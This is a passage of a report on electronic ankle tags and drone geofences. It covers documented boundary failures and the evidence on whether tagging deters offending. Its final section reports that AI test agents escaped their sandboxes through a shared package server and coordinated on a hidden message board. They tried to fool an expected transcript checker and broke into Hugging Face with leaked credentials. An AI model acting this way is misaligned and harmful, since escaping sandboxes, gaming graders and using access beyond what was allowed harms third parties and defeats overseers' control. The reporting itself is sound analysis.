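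For tags, any estimated range for how often wearers use jamming starts close to zero, since neither the surveys nor the programme counts give a confirmed number. The upper end is the number of unexplained signal losses, which could be very high in a large programme. An agency could narrow this range by sending officers with jammer detectors to a random sample of signal losses while they were happening. Finding no jammers in a sample of 300 would suggest that jamming caused fewer than about 1% of the losses. For drones, a sensor that doesn't depend on the drone's identification signal could find some of the altered aircraft that other surveys miss, but investigators would still have to recover a drone to confirm what software it was running.

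Most of the breaches that agencies and researchers have counted have simple causes. Wearers cut straps or stay out late, and pilots fly on after a warning. The counts are skewed towards these causes, because a cut strap sends an alert and a successful spoof does not. But even if many technical defeats go undetected, an agency that spent its whole budget on detecting jammers would still have to deal with the simple breaches.

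Van drivers and monitored defendants also have different motives. A driver who jams a tracker has to bring the van back in the evening and keep the job, so the tracker must appear to have had an ordinary fault. A defendant who intends to disappear gains little from a jammer, because the monitoring centre will soon notice the absence anyway and cutting the strap is quicker. The wearers with most to gain from jamming are therefore probably those who want a few unrecorded hours and plan to be home afterwards. Their breaches would look like short signal losses, which monitoring centres see every day and have the least reason to investigate.

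## Cases in which a boundary failed

The causes described in the published records of the five main cases below are ordinary ones, such as missing map data, a flat battery and alerts that nobody acted on. The records don't attribute any of the breaches to jamming, spoofing or altered firmware. These cases are well documented because someone died or was badly hurt, or because a drone hit an aircraft. Nobody investigates a tag wearer who stays out late and harms no one, so the cases show how boundaries fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

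| Case | What the device did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Army helicopter near New York, September 2017 | The drone had no data on the restriction | Deciding |
| Firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, January 2025 | The drone entered restricted airspace | Not established, possibly deciding |
| Chicago train attack, November 2025 | The tag sent repeated curfew alerts | Human response |
| Killing in Namyangju, South Korea, March 2026 | The anklet gave no early warning | Not established, probably deciding |
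| Killing of a Chicago police officer, April 2026 | The tag's battery died weeks earlier | Locating, then human response |

The descriptions of the two Chicago crimes are based on allegations by police and prosecutors.

### The Army helicopter near New York

On the evening of 21 September 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 drone collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the water near Staten Island. The collision destroyed the drone, but the helicopter landed safely with a dented rotor blade. The drone's pilot, a hobbyist, had flown it 2.5 miles away, out of his sight. He assumed it had crashed into the sea until investigators traced him through a serial number on a motor recovered from the helicopter.

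Two temporary flight restrictions banned drones from the area, one for a United Nations meeting and one for a presidential visit. The pilot had not heard of either. He told investigators that he relied on DJI's app to check whether he could fly, and it had shown no warning.

The app could not have warned him, because DJI had switched off temporary restrictions in its geofencing system. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, a fault in August 2017 had intermittently stopped some authorised users from unlocking temporarily restricted zones. After many complaints, DJI disabled the restrictions for everyone until it could fix the fault, to avoid holding up authorised flights, including firefighting and disaster recovery. It didn't tell users, and it restored the restrictions in October, after the collision.

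The drone had its position, but the software had no rule to compare it with, so the failure was in the decision step. The fault was in an authorised opening in the boundary, and DJI's temporary remedy also removed the boundary. The lack of notice made this more dangerous for pilots who took the absence of a warning as permission to fly.

The boundary would probably have failed even if DJI had left it on. The pilot's tablet had Wi-Fi but no mobile connection, so it could not download new restrictions at the launch site. To get them, he would have had to connect it somewhere else while the restrictions were active. If he had done so, the system would normally have limited the flight unless he unlocked the zone.

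A check at take-off would not have been enough to enforce the presidential restriction, which was a circle with a radius of 30 nautical miles. The pilot launched just outside it, 30.35 miles from the centre, and the drone was near an island 29.22 miles from the centre when it hit the helicopter. The software would have had to keep checking the drone's position during the flight and stop it at the edge.

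The NTSB attributed the collision to the pilot's failure to see and avoid the helicopter because he had deliberately flown the drone out of his sight. It listed his incomplete knowledge of the rules as a contributing factor. It left the software out of the probable cause, reasoning that the geofence was only advisory and that pilots are responsible for checking official sources. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, and a pilot who could see his drone might have avoided the helicopter without any software. But someone trying to prevent another collision would also want to know that a manufacturer could remove a protection from every user's drone without telling them.

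### The firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles

The collision over Los Angeles on 9 January 2025 may have had a similar cause, but the evidence is much weaker. Peter Akemann launched a DJI drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. It then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft carrying two crew members, and made a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing. Temporary restrictions prohibited drone flights near the fires, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

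In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, Akemann's lawyers cited his reliance on DJI's geofence and "the failure of that feature" as mitigating factors. DJI switched to warnings four days after the failure, so the switch can't explain it.

A missing download could explain why the geofence didn't stop Akemann's drone. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes the trade site DroneXL as saying that a DJI drone needs an internet connection before a flight to receive new temporary restrictions. If Akemann's drone had not received the data, the deciding step failed, as it did in 2017. But DroneXL was describing how the system works in general, not reporting a finding about this drone. DJI might not have added the restriction, or the drone might have had the data and failed to act on it. An investigator would need the drone's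 flight log and a record of its downloads to tell which happened.

Akemann wrote in a letter to the court that he had lost the signal and then lost contact with the drone, according to City News Service's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025). This doesn't settle the question either, because he was probably describing the radio link to his controller, and a geofence that runs on the drone should keep working when that link fails.

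The claim about the geofence doesn't appear in the Justice Department's summary of the plea agreement or in news accounts of the sentencing. Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. The judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution for repairs and for the rent Los Angeles County paid on the damaged plane during the four days it was grounded. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison and the defence for none, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

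After the collision, the county's fire and sheriff's departments and the FBI formed a task force to find drones near fires. DroneXL reports that the task force's equipment detects a drone when someone turns it on and locates the person holding the controller, so officers can go there. The teams intercepted 49 drones in one day. This approach can work even if the drone's map is out of date or its manufacturer has removed a block, but it requires officers close enough to respond.

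The US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with an average of about 18 a year over the previous seven years. The 2025 count is 74% more than the total of 125 for those seven years, not 174% more, as DroneXL reports. Some of the rise may come from better detection, and 184 of the sightings were at the Eaton and Palisades fires. The figures don't separate flights before DJI's change from those after it, so we can't tell from them whether the hard block had been keeping pilots away.

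In another case that year, Mitchell Hughes flew a drone over the Georgia stadium hosting baseball's All-Star Game, ignoring a warning on his control panel about the restrictions. He received six months' probation and a $500 fine, according to the Justice Department. Better map data would not have prevented the flight, though a hard block might have.

### Curfew alerts before the Chicago train attack

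On 17 November 2025, a man poured petrol over a 26-year-old woman on a Chicago train and set her on fire. She survived with severe burns. Federal prosecutors charged Lawrence Reed, who was wearing an ankle tag while awaiting trial for allegedly knocking a social worker unconscious. He was later due in court for a hearing on his mental competence to stand trial, according to CBS News' *Lawrence Reed, man charged with setting woman on fire*.

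In August, prosecutors asked a judge to keep Reed in jail, but the judge released him with an ankle monitor. The monitoring records list violations on 9 November, overnight on 12–13 and 14–15 November, on 15 November and on the day of the attack. Some produced "escalated alerts", which indicate prolonged or serious non-compliance. His schedule allowed him out for part of the day on Saturdays, Sundays and Tuesdays, according to a Fox News report republished by WRGA News. The attack was on a Monday, when he was not allowed to leave home.

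An alert went out just after noon that day, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Family IDs woman set on fire on CTA*. The attack began more than nine hours later, at about 9:24 p.m., according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fitzgerald, 2025), a federal agent's sworn statement. More alerts followed until about three hours after the attack. Police arrested Reed late the next morning. The complaint identifies him from surveillance footage, a transit card and his clothing. It doesn't mention his tag, but it includes only the facts needed to support the charge, so police may still have used the tag's data.

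The tag had detected and reported the breaches, so the failure was in the human response. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident* describes the intended response. A monitoring centre reviewed every alert, about 8,500 a week, or 50 an hour. Staff reported major violations, such as removing a tag, to the prosecutor and the court within 72 hours. Lower-level alerts waited until the wearer's next court date.

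The court's staff also had no power to arrest anyone. Until April 2025 the sheriff's office ran the programme as a form of home detention and enforced it with its own officers. The chief judge's office then took over new cases. The probation staff who supervised the wearers could call the police only if there was a clear threat to public safety, such as a cut strap or entry into a prohibited area. A curfew violation did not necessarily qualify.

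Prosecutors said they didn't learn of Reed's violations until after the attack, according to The Washington Times (2026). The court had previously sent escalated alerts to the prosecutor's office but had paused the practice, saying that prosecutors had raised concerns about the number of alerts. The chief prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, disputed that her office had asked for the pause, according to Particle News (2025), a news aggregator. Without the pause, the alerts might have reached a prosecutor who could ask a judge to jail Reed.

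A report to the court would not have guaranteed any action. About half the violations that officers sent to court between April and September 2025 led to requests to punish the wearer or revoke release.

### Whether the new deadlines would have helped

The three-hour threshold that replaced the 48-hour one in January 2026 was part of a set of changes by a new chief judge, Charles Beach. Under the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Circuit Court Strengthens Electronic Monitoring Oversight and Response Protocols*, a major violation must also return to court within 24 hours. If the old 72-hour reporting limit began only when an absence became a major violation, the longest permitted delays were:

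*before: 48 + 72 = 120 hours*

*after: 3 + 24 = 27 hours*

This is a large improvement, but the alert on the day of the attack would still have reached a judge too late. If Reed left home at noon on Monday and stayed out, his absence would have become a major violation at 3 p.m. The court's deadline to review it would have been 3 p.m. on Tuesday, nearly 18 hours after the attack.

The new rules could have helped more with the earlier violations. If Reed was out for at least three hours on the night of 12–13 November, then under the new rules a judge should have reviewed the case by about 14 November, three days before the attack. The judge could have issued a warrant, but could also have added conditions or postponed the matter. The published records don't include the length of that absence. When Miller (2026) collected local coverage of the reform in *Roundup*, it was also still unclear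 whether Reed had been out for three hours by the time of the attack.

A limit on the length of each absence can also miss someone who repeatedly leaves for shorter periods. Reed had five recorded violations in nine days. A rule that counted violations per person could have flagged his case without new sensors and without requiring staff to treat all 8,500 weekly alerts as urgent. The court's rules allow staff to bring shorter absences to a judge "when warranted", but this depends on someone noticing the pattern.

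### A flat battery and a warrant nobody served

The new rules were in force when the next widely reported failure began. Alphanso Talley, who was awaiting trial on carjacking-related charges, was released with a tag in December 2025. A month later the judge let him leave home for seven to 15 hours a day to attend college. He broke his curfew and missed a court date in March, and his tag's battery died early that month because he hadn't charged it, according to CBS News' *Man charged in fatal hospital shooting Chicago police officer*. From then on, the monitoring centre didn't know where he was.

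On 25 April, about seven weeks later, police arrested Talley over an armed robbery and took him to hospital because he said he had swallowed drugs. Prosecutors allege that he pulled out a gun there, killed Officer John Bartholomew and critically wounded another officer.

The locating step failed when the tag's battery died. The published accounts don't establish why Talley didn't charge it, so we can't tell whether this was a defeat in the sense used here. But he need not have stayed free for seven weeks, because a tag that stops reporting is a reason to look for the wearer.

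The Circuit Court of Cook County describes several stages between a major violation and an arrest. Probation staff check whether the alert is genuine and report it to the court by the next business day. A judge then decides whether to issue a warrant. If one is issued, it goes into a police database and the sheriff's office is notified. Finally, police have to find the person. In Talley's case, a judge had issued a warrant, but nobody had served it before the shooting, according to Axios' *246 on electronic monitoring missing in Cook County* (2026).

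There may also have been an earlier delay. The Washington Times, in an article produced with the help of AI, reported that court records showed staff had not applied the new protocols to Talley. The published accounts don't give the date of the warrant, so they don't show how many of the seven weeks passed before the judge acted.

Police located Talley on the day of the robbery with the help of a GPS device among the stolen items, not his tag. They had a working signal, a recent crime and a reason to go at once, all of which they had lacked when his tag went silent in March.

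The monitoring failure may explain why Talley was free that morning, but not how he had a gun while under police guard. Prosecutors said he had it under a blanket when officers removed his handcuffs for a scan. Serving the warrant in March or searching him thoroughly that day might have prevented the shooting.

The chief judge's office responded by publishing the figures on missing wearers and promising regular reports. It also said it was working with the sheriff's office on how quickly officers serve warrants. O'Neill Burke went further, arguing that sworn officers should arrest people who violate monitoring and that judges were using tags for defendants who should be in jail. She said tagging "makes people feel safe and they are not safe", according to WTTW News' *Cook County's Top Prosecutor, New Chief Judge Seek Improvements*.

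If slow enforcement is the problem, more officers could make tags work better. But if some defendants would attack someone within hours of leaving home, even a fast response might be too late, so the main decision is whether to release them. In October 2026, after the murder of a transit worker, O'Neill Burke said the county's monitoring system needed a permanent change in state law (Talamonti, 2026, *Illinois Quick Hits*). The Coalition to End Money Bond accused her of using the death to promote "regressive policy proposals".

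### Strap alerts that reached no one in time

A cut strap is a clearer signal than a missed curfew, but the alert can also wait days for a response. In Colorado in 2013, a parole officer took five days to check on a man whose tag had sent a tamper alert. By the time officers issued an arrest warrant, he had killed two people, including the head of the state's prison system, according to the Associated Press' *AP Impact* (2013). Colorado's 212 parole officers were handling about 15,000 alerts a month, or about 71 each. An officer could probably get through that many, but only by deciding which ones could wait, and the tamper alert needed a faster response.

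Poor communication between organisations delayed the response to a cut ankle monitor in Albuquerque, New Mexico. In August 2021, a 19-year-old murder suspect cut off his monitor and failed to appear at a halfway house. The court took 24 hours to issue a warrant and did not officially notify the police, according to the Albuquerque Police Department's *APD Not Notified Murder Suspect Cut his Ankle Monitor* (2021). The department had an interest in showing that the delay was not its fault.

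Strap alerts can work when the organisation receiving them can also make arrests, as in Charlotte, where the police ran the monitoring unit and made arrests. This avoids the delay of passing an alert from a contractor to a court and then to the police, though even a fast arrest can't prevent a crime committed in the first few hours.

### South Korea's faster response and the killing in Namyangju

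South Korea also tried to link monitoring more closely to arrest. In 2021 Kang Yoon-sung, a convicted offender, killed two women in Seoul, one before he cut off his ankle monitor and one afterwards. Over the previous five years, officers had gone out immediately in response to only 18.4% of violations. They could resolve many of the others by telephone, but the justice ministry then had to rely heavily on wearers' own accounts of where they were and why.

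In October 2021 the ministry set up rapid investigation teams with 78 members at 13 probation offices, Kim Hyung-min reported. The teams could go to the scene, investigate and make arrests, while other officers continued with routine supervision. The ministry expected this to make a visit possible after every violation. That was ambitious. Six people working 40 hours each can keep an average of only 1.4 people on duty around the clock:

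*6 × 40 ÷ 168 = 1.4*

A team of that size could respond to an occasional serious alert but would struggle with two at once in different parts of a city. The ministry said it planned to expand the teams nationwide as it gained staff.

A faster team can help only if it gets an alert before the harm occurs. On 14 March 2026, a man wearing an anklet because of earlier sexual offences stabbed a woman to death on a street in Namyangju, near Seoul. She had reported him for violence several times, and he was under orders not to contact her or come within 100 metres of her home or workplace. According to Asia Economy's *Smartwatch and No-Contact Orders Failed*, the anklet reportedly gave the authorities no early warning when he approached her.

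The most likely explanation is that the monitoring system had no rule that applied to the encounter. The man wore the anklet because of his earlier convictions, while the orders protecting the woman came from laws on domestic violence and stalking. Unless someone had entered the new restrictions into the monitoring system, it would have treated her street like any other. Even if someone had, zones around her home and workplace would not have covered her elsewhere.

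The system would have needed her position as well as his to detect him approaching her anywhere. The woman had an emergency smartwatch, but it sent her location to the police only when she pressed a button. Investigators were still trying to establish whether she had been able to press it. South Korea's monitoring centres respond when a tagged stalker approaches a victim, so the country could already link the two positions in some cases. It is unclear from the published account whether that protection covered this couple.

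The man killed the woman, then immediately damaged his ankle monitor and fled. Police caught him about 70 minutes later in a neighbouring county. A stronger strap might have made him easier to find, but it would not have prevented the killing.

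## Whether monitoring that can be defeated still reduces offending

A tag can't physically restrain its wearer, so it can reduce crime mainly by changing what the wearer decides to do. Individual cases like the killing in Namyangju can't show whether this happens, because a crime the wearer decides not to commit leaves no record. So researchers have to compare wearers with similar people who have no tag.

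### The deterrence argument

The usual explanation for why a tag might work is deterrence. A person who is thinking of breaking a rule weighs the gain against the chance and cost of getting caught, and obeys if:

*chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from the breach*

Deterrence depends on how likely the wearer thinks they are to be caught, which may differ from the real chance. With a tag, the real chance depends on whether the device records the breach and whether anyone then acts on it.

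Suppose a wearer values a night out at 10 points and avoiding a return to court at 100. Without a tag, occasional home visits would catch one absence in 20. The expected loss from going out is 5 points, so the wearer goes out. If a tag records 90% of absences and the programme acts on a quarter of those it records, the chance of returning to court rises to 22.5% and the expected loss to 22.5 points, so the wearer stays in.

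A tag can still deter a wearer who can sometimes defeat it. If the wearer hides one in five of the absences the tag would have recorded, the expected penalty falls only to 18 points, and staying in is still the better choice. But if the programme acts on only one recorded absence in ten, the expected penalty is 9 points even with a tag that nobody can defeat, and the wearer goes out.

The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, argues on similar grounds that swift and certain responses can replace severe punishments. It also reports that officers in Tennessee left 80% of 11,347 alerts from a sample of 68 wearers unresolved over ten months, which shows how uncertain the response can be. In England and Wales, auditors warned that thousands of people subject to tagging may not be actively tracked, according to Civil Service World's *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions* (2026). For people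 who know they aren't being tracked, the tagging order adds little to the chance of getting caught.

Tags could reduce crime in ways other than deterrence. A curfew keeps people away from friends who might draw them into crime, and a tag that replaces prison lets them keep a job and live with their family. The existing studies didn't contain enough information to test these explanations statistically, according to the College of Policing, so a fall in offending doesn't prove that tags deter people.

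### The Florida evaluation

One of the largest comparisons is *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring* (Bales, Mann and colleagues, 2010), a study for the US Department of Justice. It compared 5,034 medium- and high-risk offenders whom Florida had tagged at some point between 2001 and 2007 with 266,991 offenders supervised without a tag. Because the researchers could not assign tags at random, they used 122 characteristics to estimate each person's chance of getting a tag, and gave more weight to untagged people who resembled the tagged ones.

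On any given day, tagged people were 31% less likely to "fail", which meant either absconding or having their supervision revoked. The reduction was 33% for absconding alone and 30% for revocations alone. These are reductions in daily risk, so the percentage reduction in how many people eventually fail is smaller. If 40% of untagged people failed over some period, about 30% of tagged people would.

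Florida could revoke supervision for a new arrest or for a technical violation, such as breaking a curfew. The main results combine the two, so they don't include a separate estimate for new crimes.

How Bales and colleagues defined the tagged group may also have exaggerated the benefit. Some people got their tag late in their supervision, after they had already gone some time without failing. Someone who failed in the first month had less chance to join the tagged group. The researchers tried to count people as tagged only while they were wearing the device, but could not because the records often dated a revocation after the tag had come off. Most wearers got their tags early, which limits any exaggeration.

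The team also interviewed 105 wearers, 36 officers and 20 administrators. Officers and wearers generally believed that tags reduced absconding, violations and new crimes, but that they reduced absconding the least. In a Florida survey that the Niskanen Center cites, 85% of wearers said the tag did not make them less likely to abscond. This can be consistent with a 33% reduction in absconding, because most wearers may never have intended to run. If 15% would have absconded without a tag, deterring one in three of them would produce that reduction.

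The wearers may have held back in the interviews, because supervising officers asked them to take part and the conversations took place in probation offices. Many still complained freely about the tags.

### What the systematic reviews found

The College of Policing rates the effect of tagging on crime as "mixed findings". Of the 33 studies in its main review, 17 had enough data for the reviewers to combine their results. Four found a statistically significant fall in reoffending, two found a significant rise, and the other 11 found no significant difference. The combined result was a small fall that could have been due to chance.

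Belur and colleagues updated the review in 2020. Sinclair and McAlonan (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*, summarise the results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours the tag:

| Use of the tag | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite tags, all offenders | 1.17 | 0.79–1.75 |
| Sex offenders | 2.41 | 1.66–3.49 |
| "High-risk" offenders | 1.03 | 0.54–2.10 |
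| Instead of prison | 1.41 | 1.08–1.85 |
| Before sentence | 0.88 | 0.52–1.48 |
| After release from prison | 1.46 | 0.83–2.56 |

Only the results for sex offenders and for tags used instead of prison are hard to explain by chance. The others are too imprecise to rule out either a useful benefit or some harm. Only two of the 18 studies assigned people at random.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers counted. In the College's review, the seven studies that measured reconviction or return to prison found a significant benefit overall, while those that measured arrests or parole violations didn't. A tag can reduce violations and still increase the number recorded, because a larger share is detected. Suppose 100 untagged people commit 30 violations and officers discover half, or 15. If 100 tagged people commit 20 but the tags reveal 90%, officers will record 18.

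This could help explain a result from one US state, where Bouffard and Butler (2024) found that people on probation with satellite tags were 19 percentage points less likely to complete their supervision than those without. Tags also create new ways to fail, such as forgetting to charge the battery.

### Recent British studies

Three British evaluations from 2025 compared tagged people with untagged people under supervision. They cover different groups and got different results:

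| Who wore the tag | Outcome | Tagged | Untagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on community orders with a curfew | Reconvicted for an offence in the first 83 days | 17% | 22% |
| | Reconvicted for an offence in the year after the order | 39% | 38% |
| People on suspended sentences with a curfew | Reconvicted for an offence in the first 140 days | 15% | 18% |
| | Reconvicted for an offence in the year after the order | 30% | 33% |
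| Men leaving prison after theft, burglary or robbery | Reoffended within a year | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| Prison leavers in the same project | Recalled to prison within a year | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Asylum seekers on immigration bail | Out of contact at the end of the pilot | 66% | 66% |
| | Absconded | 16% | 14% |

The curfew figures come from *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* (Brunton-Smith, 2025), which studied sentences that began between 2014 and 2018. The 83 and 140 days are the median times people wore the tag. For community orders, the benefit was gone in the year after the order ended, as we would expect if the tag restrained people only while they wore it. For suspended sentences, a small difference remained. Most of the untagged group probably had no curfew, so the results measure the combined effect of the curfew and the tag.

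Sinclair and McAlonan studied satellite tags, which from 2021 were compulsory for eligible prison leavers in 19 police areas. They compared 500 tagged men with 1,208 similar men released elsewhere. The share who reoffended was seven percentage points lower among the tagged men, though the true difference could plausibly be anything from two to 12. Tagged men also committed fewer offences on average, 0.69 each compared with 1.04.

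The project checked reported crimes against wearers' movements. By the end of 2024 the police had submitted 1.2 million crimes for checking, which led to about 32,000 alerts, 237 charges and 163 convictions. The wearers may have overestimated their chance of getting caught, or they may have stayed away from crime and left little to detect. Closer supervision could also have played a part, since the ministry chose police areas partly because they already ran joint police and probation schemes for managing persistent offenders.

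Recalls to prison, formal warnings and general compliance with probation were no different. Sinclair and McAlonan concluded that the tag was a "partial situational barrier", meaning it made some crimes riskier to commit without changing wearers' behaviour more generally.

The ministers responsible were less cautious. A UK government press release quoted the prisons minister as saying "The evidence is clear that tagging works", and cited "just 160" convictions out of 3,360 offenders as evidence of deterrence. A reader could take this to mean that fewer than 5% reoffended, but the evaluation found that 26.2% did. The 160 are convictions that followed a location alert anywhere in the project, while 3,360 is the number of completed tagging orders in one part of it.

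The project also took a lot of staff time. The researchers estimated that it prevented about 1,200 offences in its first three years and used 140,000 hours of prison and probation staff time, or roughly 117 hours for each offence prevented.

The asylum pilot is the clearest failure to show a benefit. The Home Office's *GPS expansion pilot evaluation* (2025) compared 502 tagged people with 509 who only had to report in person fortnightly. The groups differed from the start. Albanians made up 88% of the tagged group and 68% of the comparison group, which also included people who had refused a tag or were too vulnerable to wear one. The pilot therefore can't rule out a benefit, but it provides no good evidence of one.

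The deterrence inequality suggests why tags might do little here. The authorities took 219 days on average to declare someone an absconder, so consequences were slow. According to Home Office staff, people who expected to win their asylum case tended to stay in touch. Someone who expects to be removed from the country has much more to gain by disappearing.

Tagging can also reduce crime by helping to return people to prison. The London mayor's office for policing (MOPAC) reported a 50% fall in charges over 24 months among people tagged in the city's domestic abuse pilot. But 232 of the 639 wearers went back to prison for breaking their release conditions, 154 of them with the help of location data, so some of the fall may be due to their being in prison rather than to deterrence.

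### Tags instead of prison

Many of the better natural experiments compare tags with prison. *The Effects of Replacing Incarceration with Electronic Monitoring* (Al Weswasi and Bäckman, 2025) examines the long-term effects of this switch on crime, deaths and exclusion from work. *The Effects of Electronic Monitoring on Offenders and their Families* (Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami, 2024) uses Sweden's 1997 national expansion of tagging for people sentenced to up to three months in prison. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013) studied Argentina, where courts assign detainees to judges at random and some judges use tags much more than others. They found that people released from tagging were less likely to be arrested again than people released from prison.

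This design deals well with selection, but it doesn't show whether the tag itself deters offending. Tagged people might do better only because prison makes people more likely to reoffend. The benefit that Belur's review found for tags used instead of prison has the same ambiguity.

A Swiss trial randomly assigned about 240 offenders to electronic tagging or community service. According to Brunton-Smith, reoffending was about ten percentage points lower in the tagged group, but the difference was not statistically significant in a trial of that size.

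### South Korea's before-and-after figures

*Electronic Monitoring against High-Risk Offenders*, from South Korea's Ministry of Justice, reports the largest drops in reoffending. Sexual reoffending averaged 14.1% in 2003–2007, before tags, and 2.1% among tagged offenders in 2015–2019. The figures for robbery fell from 14.9% to 0.2%. The ministry concludes that tagging has a proven effect.

These numbers can't show how much of the fall was due to tagging, because there is no untagged group from the later period. In the meantime, South Korea also introduced supervision after prison sentences end and, in 2019, one-to-one monitoring for the offenders it considered most dangerous. Policing, sentencing and the mix of offenders could have changed too.

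The ministry's table also doesn't say how long it followed each group. If 5% of offenders reoffended each year, about 14% would do so within three years but only 2.5% within six months. Two groups that behaved identically could therefore produce figures close to 14.1% and 2.1%. This matters especially for robbers, whom the country began tagging only in June 2014. Tags may well have helped, but a sevenfold reduction would be far larger than any in the British or Florida studies.

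### Selection, supervision and harm

Critics of the favourable studies point out that courts choose whom to tag. People tagged instead of imprisoned tend to have committed less serious offences and may have shown more remorse, as the Cato Institute's *Can electronic monitoring reduce reoffending* explains. Matching can remove measured differences, and in Florida it reduced the apparent benefit from 44% to 31%, but it can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as remorse. The British project for prison leavers is less open to this objection because tagging depended on where a person was going to live, not on a judge's opinion of them.

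Tagged people may also get more attention from their officers. Bales and colleagues controlled for the type of supervision and still found a benefit, but officers can give very different amounts of attention to people under the same type. An agency deciding whether to buy a whole programme may not need to separate the tag's effect from that of the extra attention, but it would need to before cutting staff in the hope that the tag would work alone.

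The third objection is that even an effective tag may do too much harm. Kate Weisburd and her law students examined the rules of 101 US agencies for a report described in George Washington University's *Study casts doubt on electronic ankle monitors as alternative to incarceration* (2021). Wearers often needed permission days ahead to leave home, and could go back to jail for failing to charge the device. Monitoring fees, court costs and phone and internet bills could total $2,800 to $5,000 a year. Tagged migrants told Medical Justice, a British charity, of anxiety, pain and isolation.

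In Florida, officers and wearers almost unanimously said the tag made it harder to find and keep work. In the survey cited by the Niskanen Center, 22% of wearers said they had lost a job because of it. Losing a job could also weaken deterrence, because someone without one has less to lose by getting caught.

Supporters reply that a tag is much less harmful than prison, which is a good answer when the person would otherwise be in prison. Bales and colleagues found that this was true in only about a third of Florida cases. In the others, the tag was an extra restriction, and its harms have to be weighed against the crimes it prevents.

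### Whom expected consequences deter

The better evidence suggests that tags can modestly reduce offending even though wearers can defeat them. The benefit seems to depend on the kind of offender. Brunton-Smith found that, among people on community orders, the reduction was largest for those convicted of robbery, at 12 percentage points. This fits the deterrence argument, since robbers usually want money and may decide that the risk is no longer worth it. In Florida, tags reduced failures by 26% for violent offenders and about 36% for others, although chance could explain the difference between the groups.

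A boundary that relies on expected consequences can therefore work even if wearers can defeat it, but only if they believe someone will respond. Even then, it may not deter someone who acts on impulse or expects to gain more from a breach than they could lose through punishment.

The average effect is also a poor predictor of what any one wearer will do. A fall in the reoffending rate from 33% to 26% could prevent many thefts across thousands of people, but about a quarter of the tagged men still reoffended within a year.

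## AI agents that crossed their limits in 2026

In the second half of 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In the largest case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed four smaller cases, and Meta and Google confirmed others. OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring how well their models could hack, so they had told the agents to break into something, but not into these organisations' systems.

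### OpenAI's sandbox and its impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and agents on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. The sandboxes had one authorised opening, a shared internal package server from which agents could install software. This server could go online to fetch packages. Agents exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet and also used it to leave messages for one another.

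Many of the tasks had no solution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them (22%), according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Per task, the unsolved ones therefore came up about 47 times as often as the others:

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

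Training had made the agents more likely to look for ways around their limits. OpenAI's technical report describes the main model as an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. This kind of probing became more common during one of the model's training runs. Agents had also been using the package server as a message board during training since May.

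### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers are Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

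On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another tasks and developed rules for pausing or vetoing an action.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the transcripts of their actions and fail them for not using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the days the agents spent trying to fool one did not improve their scores.

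The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure, and they also downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used someone's account at another service that OpenAI doesn't name.

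OpenAI's first statement, in July, described the agents as trying to obtain test solutions, while the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, think most of them wanted information about the scorer. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the two accounts may differ mainly in which of two common motives they emphasize.

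The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the researchers identified as the main coordinators. The researchers don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents wrote about the attack

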